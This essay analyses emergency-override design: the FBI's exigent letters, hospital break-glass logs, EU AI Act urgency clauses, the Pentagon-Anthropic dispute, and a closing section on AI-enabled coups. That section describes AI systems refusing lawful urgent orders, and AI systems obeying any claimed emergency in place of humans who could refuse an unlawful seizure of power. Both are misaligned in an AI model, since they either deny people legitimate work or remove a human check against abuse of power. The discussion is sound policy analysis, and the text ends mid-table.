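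The law had some use, since it forced repeated public votes and made the president feel obliged to claim that he had complied. In 1983 Reagan signed a law in which Congress declared that the clock had started in Lebanon and authorized the mission for 18 months. After Trump vetoed a resolution on the war in Yemen in his first term, members put some limits on US involvement into defense bills that he had to accept. These were all political bargains, though, and their strength depended on what the president needed from Congress at the time.

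### Breaking the law openly

Trump, like presidents before him, said he was following the law. Some theorists think an official who has to break the law in an emergency should say so and accept the public's judgment. Their usual example is Abraham Lincoln.

Congress was not in session when the Civil War began in April 1861. Lincoln blockaded southern ports, enlarged the army and navy without its approval, and suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a judge examine one's detention. When Congress met on July 4, he told it that he had taken the main military steps, "whether strictly legal or not", because the public demanded them and the danger required them, and that he trusted Congress to ratify them. He was less candid about suspending habeas corpus, arguing that the Constitution already allowed it. In August, Congress approved his orders on the army, navy and militia as if it had authorized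 them in advance, but it did not pass a law on habeas corpus until 1863.

Oren Gross, a law professor, turned this approach into a general theory in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). Under his "extra-legal measures" model, officials may break the law when they believe a grave danger to the public requires it, but they must openly admit what they did. The public then decides, through elections, legislators, prosecutors or juries, whether to approve. If it refuses, the official may lose office, pay damages or go to prison.

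Gross wants such acts to remain illegal because emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. If judges stretch the law to permit an extreme act, later officials can use the wider rule in ordinary times. If the act remains illegal, the next official has to take the same personal risk.

One objection is that a frightened public approves too easily, especially when the victims are few or unpopular. In February 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt authorized the army to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Congress backed the policy with criminal penalties the next month. Congress did not apologize until 1988, after many victims had died, and it then granted $20,000 to each survivor.

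Another objection is that approval sets a precedent even if nobody changes the law. Later presidents can point to Lincoln and say that Congress accepted what he did. Executive branch lawyers already argue this way about war. As Anderson describes, they treat two centuries of unauthorized military action, to which Congress seldom objected, as evidence of what the Constitution permits.

Gross replied that officials cannot know in advance whether the public will approve. That uncertainty should make them hesitate, particularly before an extreme act, because they could face severe penalties if they misjudge the danger or the public mood. A rule that clearly permits an act removes this personal risk, which makes Gross's argument better than it may seem.

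But uncertainty deters only if refusal is a real possibility and would have consequences for the official. Lincoln had good reason to expect approval, because most southern members had left Congress. A modern president faces little legal risk, so p and F in the formula are both small. Removal from office takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and in 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

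The 2026 midterm elections were probably the closest thing to a public verdict on the Iran war. Republicans suffered sweeping defeats on November 3. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*, linked the defeats largely to frustration with the war. The voters' refusal removed other Republicans from office but did not end the war. Trump was not on the ballot and cannot run again, and the Senate supported him again 16 days later. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects them to fall well short of the votes needed to override a veto.

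Gross's model also depends on officials admitting that they broke the law, and they have a strong reason not to. An official who finds a lawyer willing to call the act legal can avoid both the confession and the request for approval.

A designer can test an emergency override by asking what would change the next day if the reviewer refused approval. Under FISA, the surveillance would have to end, and in *King*, prosecutors lost their evidence. If no available remedy would give a refusal any effect, the override grants permission without review, however soon the invoker has to report. The designer should then either require prior authorization for the part of the act that can't be undone or openly accept that the invoker's decision is final.

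## Detecting abuse and routine use

Refusing retroactive approval, even with real consequences, does little good if reviewers see only a few of the cases, or so many that they stop looking closely. People can use overrides too often, without good grounds, or without anyone checking, and each problem can occur without the others. For example, staff on a trauma ward may override access limits every night for good medical reasons, while a clerk who does so once a year to look up a former spouse hardly affects the hospital's override figures.

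No reliable rate of abuse appears to have been published for police entries, FISA emergencies or break-glass access. Frequent use is better documented. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved emergency surveillance at nearly 50 times the earlier yearly rate, and hospital logs show overrides becoming part of ordinary work. Proven abuse is much rarer, but this is not very reassuring because many uses are never properly reviewed. In the best-documented case, investigators counted hundreds of emergencies claimed by the FBI but could not establish how many were real.

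### The FBI's exigent letters

US law generally forbids phone companies to give the government their customers' calling records. In 2003, the FBI could demand the records in terrorism and espionage cases with a national security letter. The letter needs no judge's approval, but a senior official must certify that the records are relevant to an authorized investigation. Congress had also provided an emergency override, which let a company volunteer records if it reasonably believed that someone faced immediate danger of death or serious injury. FBI staff instead used a third method, which no law provided for.

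The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010) traces the use of these letters to the FBI's New York office after the September 11 attacks. A phone company had placed an analyst there to help the investigation. Agents at first gave the analyst grand jury subpoenas, but later used letters promising that a subpoena would follow. The practice spread to FBI headquarters in 2003, when the FBI created the Communications Analysis Unit to study phone records for terrorism investigations. Three phone companies stationed employees in the unit's office under contracts with the FBI.

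From March 2003 to November 2006, the unit's staff issued at least 722 of these "exigent letters" to the three companies. They issued 70 in 2003, 323 in 2004, 294 in 2005 and 35 in 2006. Nearly all the letters asked for records "due to exigent circumstances" and stated that the FBI had already sent subpoena requests to federal prosecutors, but in most cases nobody had requested a subpoena.

Some staff took "exigent" to mean a threat to life, while others thought it covered any high-priority case, or one in which a senior official wanted the information. They used the letters for bomb threats and kidnappings, but also to find fugitives and the sources of news leaks. In one large operation, they requested records for hundreds of numbers associated with a terrorist who was already dead. The supervisors of that operation told investigators that the circumstances were not exigent.

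Three supervisory agents signed 352 of the letters, nearly half the total. One said that phone company employees often handed him a letter to sign after he already had the records. An analyst from one company had put an icon on his computer desktop that produced the letters quickly. Another agent, who signed 61, said that when he was busy he signed what his staff gave him.

Staff sometimes requested records with neither a legal demand nor an exigent letter, asking by email, by telephone, in person and on sticky notes. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that they had done this for more than 3,500 phone numbers. Staff also took "sneak peeks", in which a company employee looked up a number and described the records or let an agent read them on the screen. *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2010) quotes a senior counterterrorism official who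 said it was "like having the ATM in your living room".

The phone companies could have acted as a check, but their employees sat among the agents, used FBI email accounts and went to the same happy hours. One analyst said it wasn't his place "to police the police". An employee of a second company refused the first exigent letter he saw. His supervisor told him to accept such letters but to make sure he got the legal papers afterwards. He later said he learned something about the underlying case less than a quarter of the time.

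### A backlog and eleven blanket letters

The promised legal papers were meant to work as retroactive approval. But the unit had no authority to issue national security letters, so it had to ask other FBI offices for them. Those offices had little reason to hurry once the records had arrived, and some never replied. In January 2005, two of the companies listed 188 phone numbers for which they still had not received the papers. That was about two-thirds of the numbers the unit had asked them about in 2004.

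The unit couldn't check these lists against its own files because it had kept no copies of the letters. It started a tracking database in February 2005, but staff found it cumbersome and soon stopped using it. Investigators eventually had to subpoena the letters from the phone companies.

FBI lawyers knew about the practice by December 2004. They treated late paperwork as the main problem and offered to help the unit get national security letters faster. None of them asked to see an exigent letter until May 2006, two days after investigators questioned one of the lawyers. That lawyer then changed the text to promise a national security letter rather than a subpoena, and told the unit it could continue.

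Between May and October 2006, senior counterterrorism officials signed 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover records the FBI already had. The agent who drafted the first one recalled that the unit's chief seemed "quite giddy about getting the books cleared up". A national security letter cannot legally approve an earlier disclosure, and nothing in the 11 letters indicated that the FBI already held the records. The first three listed 927 phone numbers, including some from domestic terrorism or ordinary criminal cases, for which the FBI may not use such letters.

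The missing paperwork also led to false statements to the court. Investigators and Justice Department lawyers examined 37 FISC applications that might have relied on these records and found five inaccurate statements in four sworn declarations. FBI agents had told the court they got phone information through a national security letter or subpoena, when it had come from exigent letters, an emergency request, a conversation and someone's trash. Three of the four cases were emergency applications, so records from one override had helped to justify another.

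The Justice Department told the court that the errors were not material, and later explained that the phone information was correct. The Office of the Inspector General accepted this under the court's rules, but it regarded any false statement to the court as serious and thought other applications probably contained similar false statements. Four faulty declarations in 37 applications would be about 11%, but this does not estimate the rate for all FISA applications because investigators had picked ones likely to be affected.

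In one exigent letter, the FBI requested the phone records of reporters at the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. The agent on the case said he had told nobody there was an emergency, and the agent who signed the letter did not recall hearing of one. Nobody had obtained the Attorney General's approval, which federal rules required. The records stayed in an FBI database for more than three years, until investigators found them.

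### Sorting the records years later

The FBI banned exigent letters in March 2007. It then had to decide what to do with records on 4,379 phone numbers that appeared in the exigent letters or the blanket letters. A team of lawyers, agents and analysts applied these tests in order:

1. If the FBI had issued a valid legal demand at any time, before or after getting the records, it kept them.
2. If not, it checked whether there had been an open investigation at the time and whether the records were relevant to one that was still open. If so, it issued a new national security letter and kept the records.
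3. If not, it kept the records if the facts at the time could have met the legal test for an emergency disclosure.
4. It deleted the rest.

The FBI kept records for 3,352 numbers, or 76%. Of these, 1,405 passed the first test, 1,800 the second and 147 the third. It deleted records for 739 numbers, or 17%, and found no records in its databases for the other 288.

The tests were too generous for the 17% to measure the share of unjustified requests. The first test accepted demands issued after the fact. In the partial data the FBI supplied, national security letters covered 1,104 numbers, and for 946 of them the letter came after the records. The 147 numbers in the third group don't show how rare real emergencies were either, because the team asked about an emergency only when the first two tests had failed. The share of exigent letters that concerned a real emergency is unknown and, with so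 few reasons on file, will probably remain so.

The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Report by the Office of the Inspector General* (2010) records a hearing at which Valerie Caproni, the FBI's general counsel, defended this process. Caproni called the letters a failure of internal control but said that "many, many times there was an emergency". Representative Jerrold Nadler pointed out that she had promised Congress in 2007 that the FBI would destroy any records not relevant to an authorized investigation. Under the third test, the FBI had kept some records even though no relevant investigation was open when it got them. Caproni replied that the issue was timing, since the records had been relevant to the FBI's work. Justice Department prosecutors had declined to bring charges.

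The FBI also argued that companies could lawfully have volunteered many of the records, and some requests may well have met the legal test for an emergency. After reading a draft of the inspector general's report, the FBI added that the law let companies volunteer certain records even without an emergency. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the government, agreed in January 2010, but the details of this legal authority are classified.

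This defense may reduce the number of requests that broke the law, but it does little to justify the way the FBI made them. The first argument requires a company to believe that someone is in danger, and the companies' employees usually knew nothing about the case. The FBI never relied on the second argument while it was collecting the records. If reviewers accept any justification that lawyers can find years later, people using an override have little reason to make sure it is justified at the time.

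### Which design choices failed

The exigent letters failed on all six of the choices that make up an emergency override.

| Choice | What happened | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Exigent" had no agreed meaning | The existing legal test of danger to life |
| Invoker | Staff who could not sign national security letters signed exigent letters | A short list of senior officials |
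| Scope and duration | Only 77 of the 722 letters gave a range of dates | Required dates on every request |
| Record | The unit kept no copies and did not require reasons | A copy and a reason before any records arrived |
| Review | Legal papers had no deadline, and many never came | A deadline and one person responsible for meeting it |
| Consequence of refusal | Companies kept supplying records when papers did not arrive | No further records until the FBI had cleared the backlog |

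The missing record did the most lasting damage because it left later reviewers unable to judge the other five. But the practice probably went on so long because there was no consequence for missing papers. If the companies had stopped answering requests after a week without papers, FBI managers would have noticed the backlog in 2003.

One company did tighten its procedure. From October 10, 2006, its employee stamped each exigent letter with the legal definition of an emergency and would not hand over records until the requester had initialed it. The stamp appeared on only 13 letters, and the last known exigent letter to any of the companies is dated November 13. Investigators were already asking questions by then, so the letters did not stop only because of the stamp. But it shows how easily a company could have made FBI staff say whether anyone was in danger.

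The FBI case also shows that a falling override rate can be misleading. After a lawyer warned the unit in April 2005 not to assume that every request was an emergency, it issued fewer exigent letters, but requests by email, telephone and sticky note continued. Someone who counted only the letters would have thought the problem was going away.

### Overrides in hospital records

Hospitals have the opposite problem. Their software records so many overrides that nobody can review them properly. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined access logs from a Norwegian hospital record system that let staff open a patient's file by claiming an exception. In one month, over 40% of the system's users claimed an exception, and staff opened the records of more than half of the patients this way. They concluded that the exception was used too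 often and too widely to count as exceptional.

These figures measure frequency and don't establish how much of the use was improper. A nurse who claims an exception to treat a patient on another ward has done nothing wrong. Rostad and Edsberg could not separate such cases from snooping, because the log was huge and many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases that explained little. They considered it infeasible to audit the log for misuse.

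The more informative reasons were still useful because they showed what work the normal rules did not allow for. If many staff write "patient transferred from another ward", the hospital can change the software so that access moves with the patient. Managers can make such a change without deciding whether any particular use was honest.

More recent evidence on misuse is thin. In Denmark, auditors check a random sample of health record access logs twice a year. According to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*, they find a small number of abuse cases each year, some serious enough for a court to sentence the offender. The small number is reassuring, but it covers all access to records, not just overrides. It also depends on how many log entries the auditors read, since ten cases would be alarming in a sample of 1,000 but not in a sample of a million.

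Denmark also has a safeguard that does not depend on sampling. If a general practitioner or specialist with no known treatment relationship opens a patient's record, the patient gets a letter. Patients can recognize an ex-husband or a neighbor whom an auditor would see only as another doctor. The letters will also alarm some patients whose doctors had a good reason to open the record, such as advising a colleague.

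Hospitals can also create routine overrides by putting the warning on too many charts, such as those of all employees and their close relatives. The AMA advises against this because of the extra work for clinicians, but it probably also makes abuse harder to detect, because someone who sees the same warning several times a day will soon stop reading it and start typing whatever is quickest. If charts are restricted only on request, as the AMA recommends, employees may not think to ask until a colleague has already looked. A hospital could reduce that risk by offering the restriction when it hires someone and again when they first become a patient.

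### Emergency home searches in Germany

Germany's constitution requires a judge's order to search a home, except where there is "danger in delay" (*Gefahr im Verzug*), when the law lets prosecutors and some police officers order the search themselves. Over the years, officials came to use this exception for most everyday searches. The size of the shift is uncertain because Germany appears to have kept no national count of searches with and without a judge's order, and the evidence came mainly from legal scholars and practitioners.

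The Federal Constitutional Court tried to reverse it in a ruling on February 20, 2001. The court held that a judge's order must be the rule and that officials must interpret "danger in delay" narrowly. They need facts about the particular case that show why waiting would endanger the evidence. Speculation is not enough, and neither is a general belief, based on police experience, that suspects tend to destroy evidence. Officials must also write down their reasons at the time, and courts must decide whether there was an emergency without deferring to the officials' judgment.

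These requirements would have done little good if police still couldn't reach a judge in the evening, so the court also told the authorities to organize the courts so that judges would be available. In 2019 it required that a judge be reachable every day from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and also at night in places where the need goes beyond isolated cases. Many of the earlier emergencies had probably arisen because the court was closed. After-the-fact review couldn't change that, but with a judge on call, police can make an ordinary application instead.

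### Forged emergency requests

Sometimes the person who invokes an override has no right to use it. The provision that the FBI should have used for phone records also covers internet companies, which receive "emergency data requests" from police. Typically, an officer writes that someone will die or be badly hurt unless the company quickly identifies the owner of an account. Criminals fake these requests, often sending them from hacked police email accounts.

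In March 2022, Bloomberg News reported that hackers had deceived Apple and Meta this way the year before. The companies gave them customers' addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses, which the hackers could use to harass or defraud people. The FBI warned companies in November 2024 that criminals were still sending forged requests from stolen government accounts.

A company employee who receives such a request faces much the same choice as the phone company employees at the FBI. Refusing a real request could lead to someone's death, while granting a forged one harms a customer the employee will never meet. The law requires only that the company believe in good faith that there is an emergency. There is no reliable count of successful forgeries, because a company can count only those it later discovers.

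Checking the sender's identity would stop many forged requests. The employee can call the police force on a number found independently, rather than the one in the message. The call takes a few minutes and doesn't require the police to prove the emergency first. The company could also write to a senior officer at the same force within a day, list the records it had handed over and ask for confirmation. If nobody there recognized the request, the company would know it had been deceived and could warn the customer. This second check comes too late to protect the data, but it lets the company measure how often forgeries succeed.

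### Five measures to monitor

An organization that wants to catch these problems early can calculate five figures each month.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a bad result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Overrides divided by all comparable acts | Normal permission is too slow or too narrow, or misuse is growing |
| Refusal rate | Refusals divided by completed reviews | If high, careless use; if always zero, possibly a lenient reviewer |
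| Repeat invokers | Share of overrides by the most frequent users | A few people rely on the override, or have a job that needs it |
| Missing reasons | Share of overrides with no reason or only a stock phrase | Reviewers cannot judge the uses |
| Time to review | Days from the act to a decision, and the age of the oldest open case | A backlog is forming |

None of these figures proves abuse, and each is easy to misread by itself. An anesthesiologist called all over the hospital will override more often than a dermatologist, so it makes sense to compare people with others in the same job. The meaning of a zero refusal rate depends on whether the reviewer has completed 200 reviews or none.

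Average time to review can mislead if it includes only completed reviews, because it omits overrides that were never reviewed. If a hospital has 40 overrides in a month, reviews 10 within two days and never reviews the other 30, its average is two days at most. The age of the oldest open case would reveal the problem within weeks. At the FBI, some requests waited up to 20 months for legal papers.

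Two of these measures would have exposed the exigent letters without any legal analysis. Three people signed nearly half of them, and almost none had a record of why the FBI needed the phone data. The override rate would have been less useful. The unit issued about 27 letters a month in 2004 and about 25 a month in 2005, so a manager who took 2004 as normal would have seen nothing unusual the next year.

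Monitoring also has to cover ways people bypass the override. The FBI could have compared the number of phone records entering its databases with the number of legal demands and documented emergencies. A hospital can look for logins to the same account from two places at once, which may mean staff are sharing passwords. These checks should help show whether a fall in overrides is real or reflects more bypassing. Sampling, which helps catch individual snoops, is a separate task.

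### Setting an alarm that a slow rise cannot evade

The number of overrides varies from month to month by chance, so managers need a rule for deciding when an increase deserves attention. Suppose a hospital has 20,000 record accesses a month, and a careful review finds that 40 overrides a month, or 0.2% of accesses, is normal.

If overrides happen independently and at a steady average rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. The square root of 40 is about 6.3. A common choice is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations above the average:

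40 + 3√40 ≈ 59.

By chance alone, the count would exceed 59 in about one month in 500. A month with 75 overrides would therefore raise an alarm, and managers should review the cases to find out why. The alarm should not count as evidence against anyone, because the cause may be innocent. A bus crash, for example, can cause 20 overrides in one evening, which breaks the assumption that overrides are independent.

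Now suppose that overrides grow by 5% a month as staff discover how convenient they are. After two years, the expected count is

40 × 1.05²⁴ ≈ 129,

more than three times the original level. Whether the hospital notices depends on its baseline, the figure it treats as normal. If it resets the baseline each month to the previous month's count, it compares 42 with 40, then about 44 with 42, and so on. By the final month it is comparing 129 with 123, and the alarm level has risen to about 156. Random variation might set off an alarm at some point, but the growth itself never would.

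With the baseline fixed at 40, the expected count passes 59 in the eighth month. Managers would then have a good chance of noticing the trend when overrides had risen by about half.

The hospital should base its alarm level on a fixed rate of overrides rather than a fixed count, or it will get false alarms when it becomes busier. If accesses rise to 30,000 a month, the old rate of 0.2% would produce 60 overrides, and the alarm level would be about 83. The hospital should also check yearly totals, which can reveal smaller changes. A lasting rise from 40 to 48 overrides a month would seldom cross the monthly alarm level of 59, but it would produce 576 overrides over a year, which is above the yearly level of about 546.

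A fixed baseline can make existing bad habits look normal. If the Norwegian hospitals had set their baseline using the month of the study, they would have accepted an override rate that the researchers considered far too high. Before fixing a baseline, reviewers should examine every override from at least one typical month, or a large random sample if there are too many, and exclude those that were unjustified or routine. After that, managers should change the baseline only for a documented reason, such as the opening of a new emergency department.

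When reviewers investigating an alarm find a recurring kind of case, the hospital should add an ordinary access rule for it and then lower the baseline. Suppose that 30 of the 40 monthly overrides come from night nurses covering a second ward. Once those nurses have normal access to its patients, about 10 overrides a month remain, so the baseline should drop to 10 and the alarm level to about 19. If the hospital kept the old limit of 59, overrides could grow almost sixfold before triggering a review.

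## Letting officials use AI systems before approval

When police enter a home or the FBI collects phone records, people do most of the work, and any of them can object. An official can now give part of that work to an AI system, for example by having software search every camera in a city for one face. A person still decides that there is an emergency, but far fewer people may be needed to carry out the order.

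### Urgency clauses in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has three clauses that let authorities use an AI system before they get the approval the act normally requires.

Article 5 covers live remote biometric identification, in which software compares people in a public place with a list of wanted or missing people as they pass a camera. The act bans police from using it except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The country must also have a law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance.

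In a "duly justified situation of urgency", police may start using an AI system without approval if they request approval without undue delay and within 24 hours, according to the text reproduced by Prighter, a compliance company. If the court refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

*Recital 35 Authorisation obligation*, on ai-act-law.eu, describes a situation as urgent when it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to get approval first. Under the recital, police should use the system as little as possible and explain why they could not ask earlier. A recital guides courts but does not bind them as an article does. Still, this one gives the reviewer reason to examine whether there was an emergency, which a FISC judge does not have to decide.

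The 24-hour limit applies only to the request, and the act sets no deadline for the court's decision. Suppose police scan the crowd at a football match on Saturday, apply on Sunday and hear on Wednesday that the court has refused. The scan ended days ago, so the court can only have the results deleted. National lawmakers could fix this by requiring the scan to stop if no judge has approved it within, for example, 48 hours.

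Deleting the images and matches protects the people police scanned, but it could also destroy evidence those people would need to sue. Police should therefore keep a record of who ordered the search, when, and why, even after the deletion.

Article 26 covers identification after the fact, such as running software on last week's recordings to find a suspect. Police must request approval beforehand or within 48 hours, except when they are first trying to identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. They do not have to claim urgency to ask afterwards, so the 48-hour window is not really an emergency override.

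Article 46 concerns approval of the system itself. A high-risk AI system normally has to pass an assessment before anyone uses it, though a national regulator can authorize temporary use while the assessment continues. In urgent cases, police or civil protection authorities may start using the system without that authorization. The regulator may approve only a system that meets the act's technical requirements, so it could refuse even if the emergency was real.

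| Clause | When authorities may act first | Deadline for the request | If the reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5, live identification | Justified urgency | 24 hours | Stop, and delete all data and results |
| Article 26, identification from recordings | No urgency needed | 48 hours | Stop, and delete the linked personal data |
| Article 46, unassessed high-risk systems | Urgent reasons of public security, or an imminent threat to life | "Without undue delay" | Stop, and discard all results |

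Only the first of these clauses has much practical effect yet. Article 5 has applied since February 2025. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amending law took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, will now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, police who search recordings do not have to follow the 48-hour rule, although national law and data protection law may limit them. Article 46 is an exception to the high-risk rules, so authorities will have little use for it before those rules apply.

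Evidence about live identification should come from annual reports that national regulators send to the European Commission. The reports must include the number of requests courts decided and the results, so readers could calculate a refusal rate. But the act does not require a separate count of urgent uses, so the combined figures could obscure what happens in urgent cases, as they can in US and British surveillance statistics.

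### The Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons

In Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) sets its policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Under the January 2023 version, a group of senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need".

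The military must get the waiver before going ahead, so it is a faster kind of prior authorization and involves no retroactive approval. The deputy secretary belongs to the same department as the officials who want the weapon, and the waiver sets no deadline for the review they skipped. A waiver covers a type of weapon rather than a single act, so one decision could lead to thousands of attacks. The weapon still needs a separate legal review.

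The directive exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review. These include systems that intercept sudden or massed attacks on a base or a crewed ship, as long as a human operator supervises them and they target objects such as missiles rather than people. The department judged in advance that such cases leave no time for individual decisions.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. The department's AI policies changed quickly in 2026, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check for a newer version in the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*.

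### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2025 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic began arguing about whether a supplier should be able to restrict how the military uses its AI system. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The contract terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

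According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in fall 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do.

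The best-known exchange was about a hypothetical missile attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Amodei in early December whether Anthropic would refuse to help because of its ban on autonomous weapons if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. People familiar with the administration's view said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

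Anthropic called that account "patently false". Its spokesman said every version of the contract language it proposed would have allowed missile defense.

Michael gave his own version to Pirate Wires, describing a scenario in which the military had 90 seconds to act and no human could do the job. He said Anthropic's team accepted that this might be an exception but told him, "just call me every time something happens and you need an exception". He said 20 people in the room could confirm it.

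The accounts differ on some details. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a *Washington Post* report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes an intercontinental missile and places the meeting in January. In a declaration to the court, Michael dated the meeting to December 4, 2025, and said Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call "in real time" for an exception to one of the company's restrictions. The passage the judge quoted does not mention missiles.

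Both sides say that Anthropic was willing to make an exception for missile defense, but they disagree about whether the military would have had to ask each time. Someone at the meeting may well have suggested a phone call, but the judge found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage restrictions. If Anthropic's contract drafts allowed missile defense, as the company says, the military would not have needed to call.

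A call would be useless in a 90-second attack. The better solution is to approve missile defense in advance as a category, as Directive 3000.09 does for some defensive weapons. But Michael's broader complaint was that nobody can list every emergency beforehand. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

A contract could deal with unforeseen cases by letting the military override a restriction in an emergency and report it within a day. Anthropic would be a poor reviewer because it can't see how the Pentagon uses its model and much of the work is secret. An inspector general with security clearance could review the reports instead. The consequence of the reviewer refusing approval would also need to be clear. For example, the military could be barred from using the system that way again without prior approval.

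The Pentagon might not have welcomed questions even after Claude had been used. An Anthropic employee reportedly asked Palantir, a contractor, about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Palantir told the Pentagon, which later cited an incident of this kind as a sign of hostility. Anthropic denied expressing concern, and the court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

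### How the courts ruled

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems, and accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, as of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October.

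Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts have split. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in November.

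The designation itself took effect immediately, and Anthropic then had 30 days to appeal. Lin held that the government should have given the company a chance to respond beforehand and had shown no urgency that excused skipping that step. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, explains that the appeals court accepted immediate action under the other law on urgent national security grounds.

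The appeals court's concern applies to limits built into a model more than to limits written in a contract. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its restrictions on the Pentagon, or to change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. If a commander had broken the contract during an attack, Anthropic could have complained or sued only afterward.

A model can still refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. There would be no time for such a fix during a missile attack, so the military needs to test beforehand how a model responds to the urgent orders it may receive.

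The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* supports the government, arguing that a supplier should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations" because voters can't remove a company's executives. This is a good reason to keep Anthropic out of decisions during an operation, but a weaker reason to reject limits that both sides agree on in advance, since the Pentagon can choose another supplier.

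"All lawful uses" also leaves open who decides what is lawful. Michael told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would follow existing law but would not let suppliers set its rules. In an emergency, the department's own lawyers would usually decide what that law allows, perhaps interpreting it as permissively as presidents' lawyers have interpreted the War Powers Resolution.

### When an AI system obeys any claimed emergency

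On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, saying he had to protect the country from "anti-state forces". South Korea's constitution lets the president do this without prior approval, but the president must end martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Soldiers went to the assembly building. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he did not obey. Yoon denied giving the order. Of the assembly's 300 members, 190 got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

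The constitution's review worked partly because the soldiers used little force to prevent it. If Yoon had controlled drones and armed robots that obeyed any order with a valid presidential credential, lawmakers might never have reached the chamber to vote.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Leaders who want to seize power have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse, delay or warn others. The researchers argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of these people. They worry especially about AI systems that are loyal, openly or in secret, to one leader rather than to an institution, and about a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems.

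A simple calculation shows how much protection numbers can give. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 100 people, each of whom has a 2% chance of stopping it by refusing or raising the alarm. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If AI systems do most of the work and only 5 people are needed, the chance falls to about 10%. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is unrealistic because soldiers watch what their colleagues do. Replacing the other 95 people with copies of one AI model would not restore the protection, because the copies would probably all respond to the order in much the same way.

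One response is to build AI systems that refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when their users want them to break one. They warn that agents without this limit could become "AI henchmen" that commit crimes for their users without the fear of prison that restrains a human accomplice.

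This would block plainly illegal orders, such as one to arrest legislators on their way to a vote. It helps less when the law gives the official emergency powers and the only question is whether the emergency is real. A system that followed South Korean law would have had to judge whether "anti-state forces" really threatened the country. If it accepted the president's word, it would have treated the declaration as valid, but if it made its own assessment, it could have blocked a president responding to a real invasion.

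So the appeals court's worry also deserves weight. Suppose commanders give an AI system 1,000 urgent and lawful orders over several years and it wrongly refuses 1% of them. That makes 10 failures, some of which could lead to deaths. An enemy might also learn what makes the system refuse and create those conditions just before attacking.

The right balance between the two dangers depends largely on what the system can check for itself and how much harm a false claim could do.

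| Use | What the system can check | Harm if the claim is false | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
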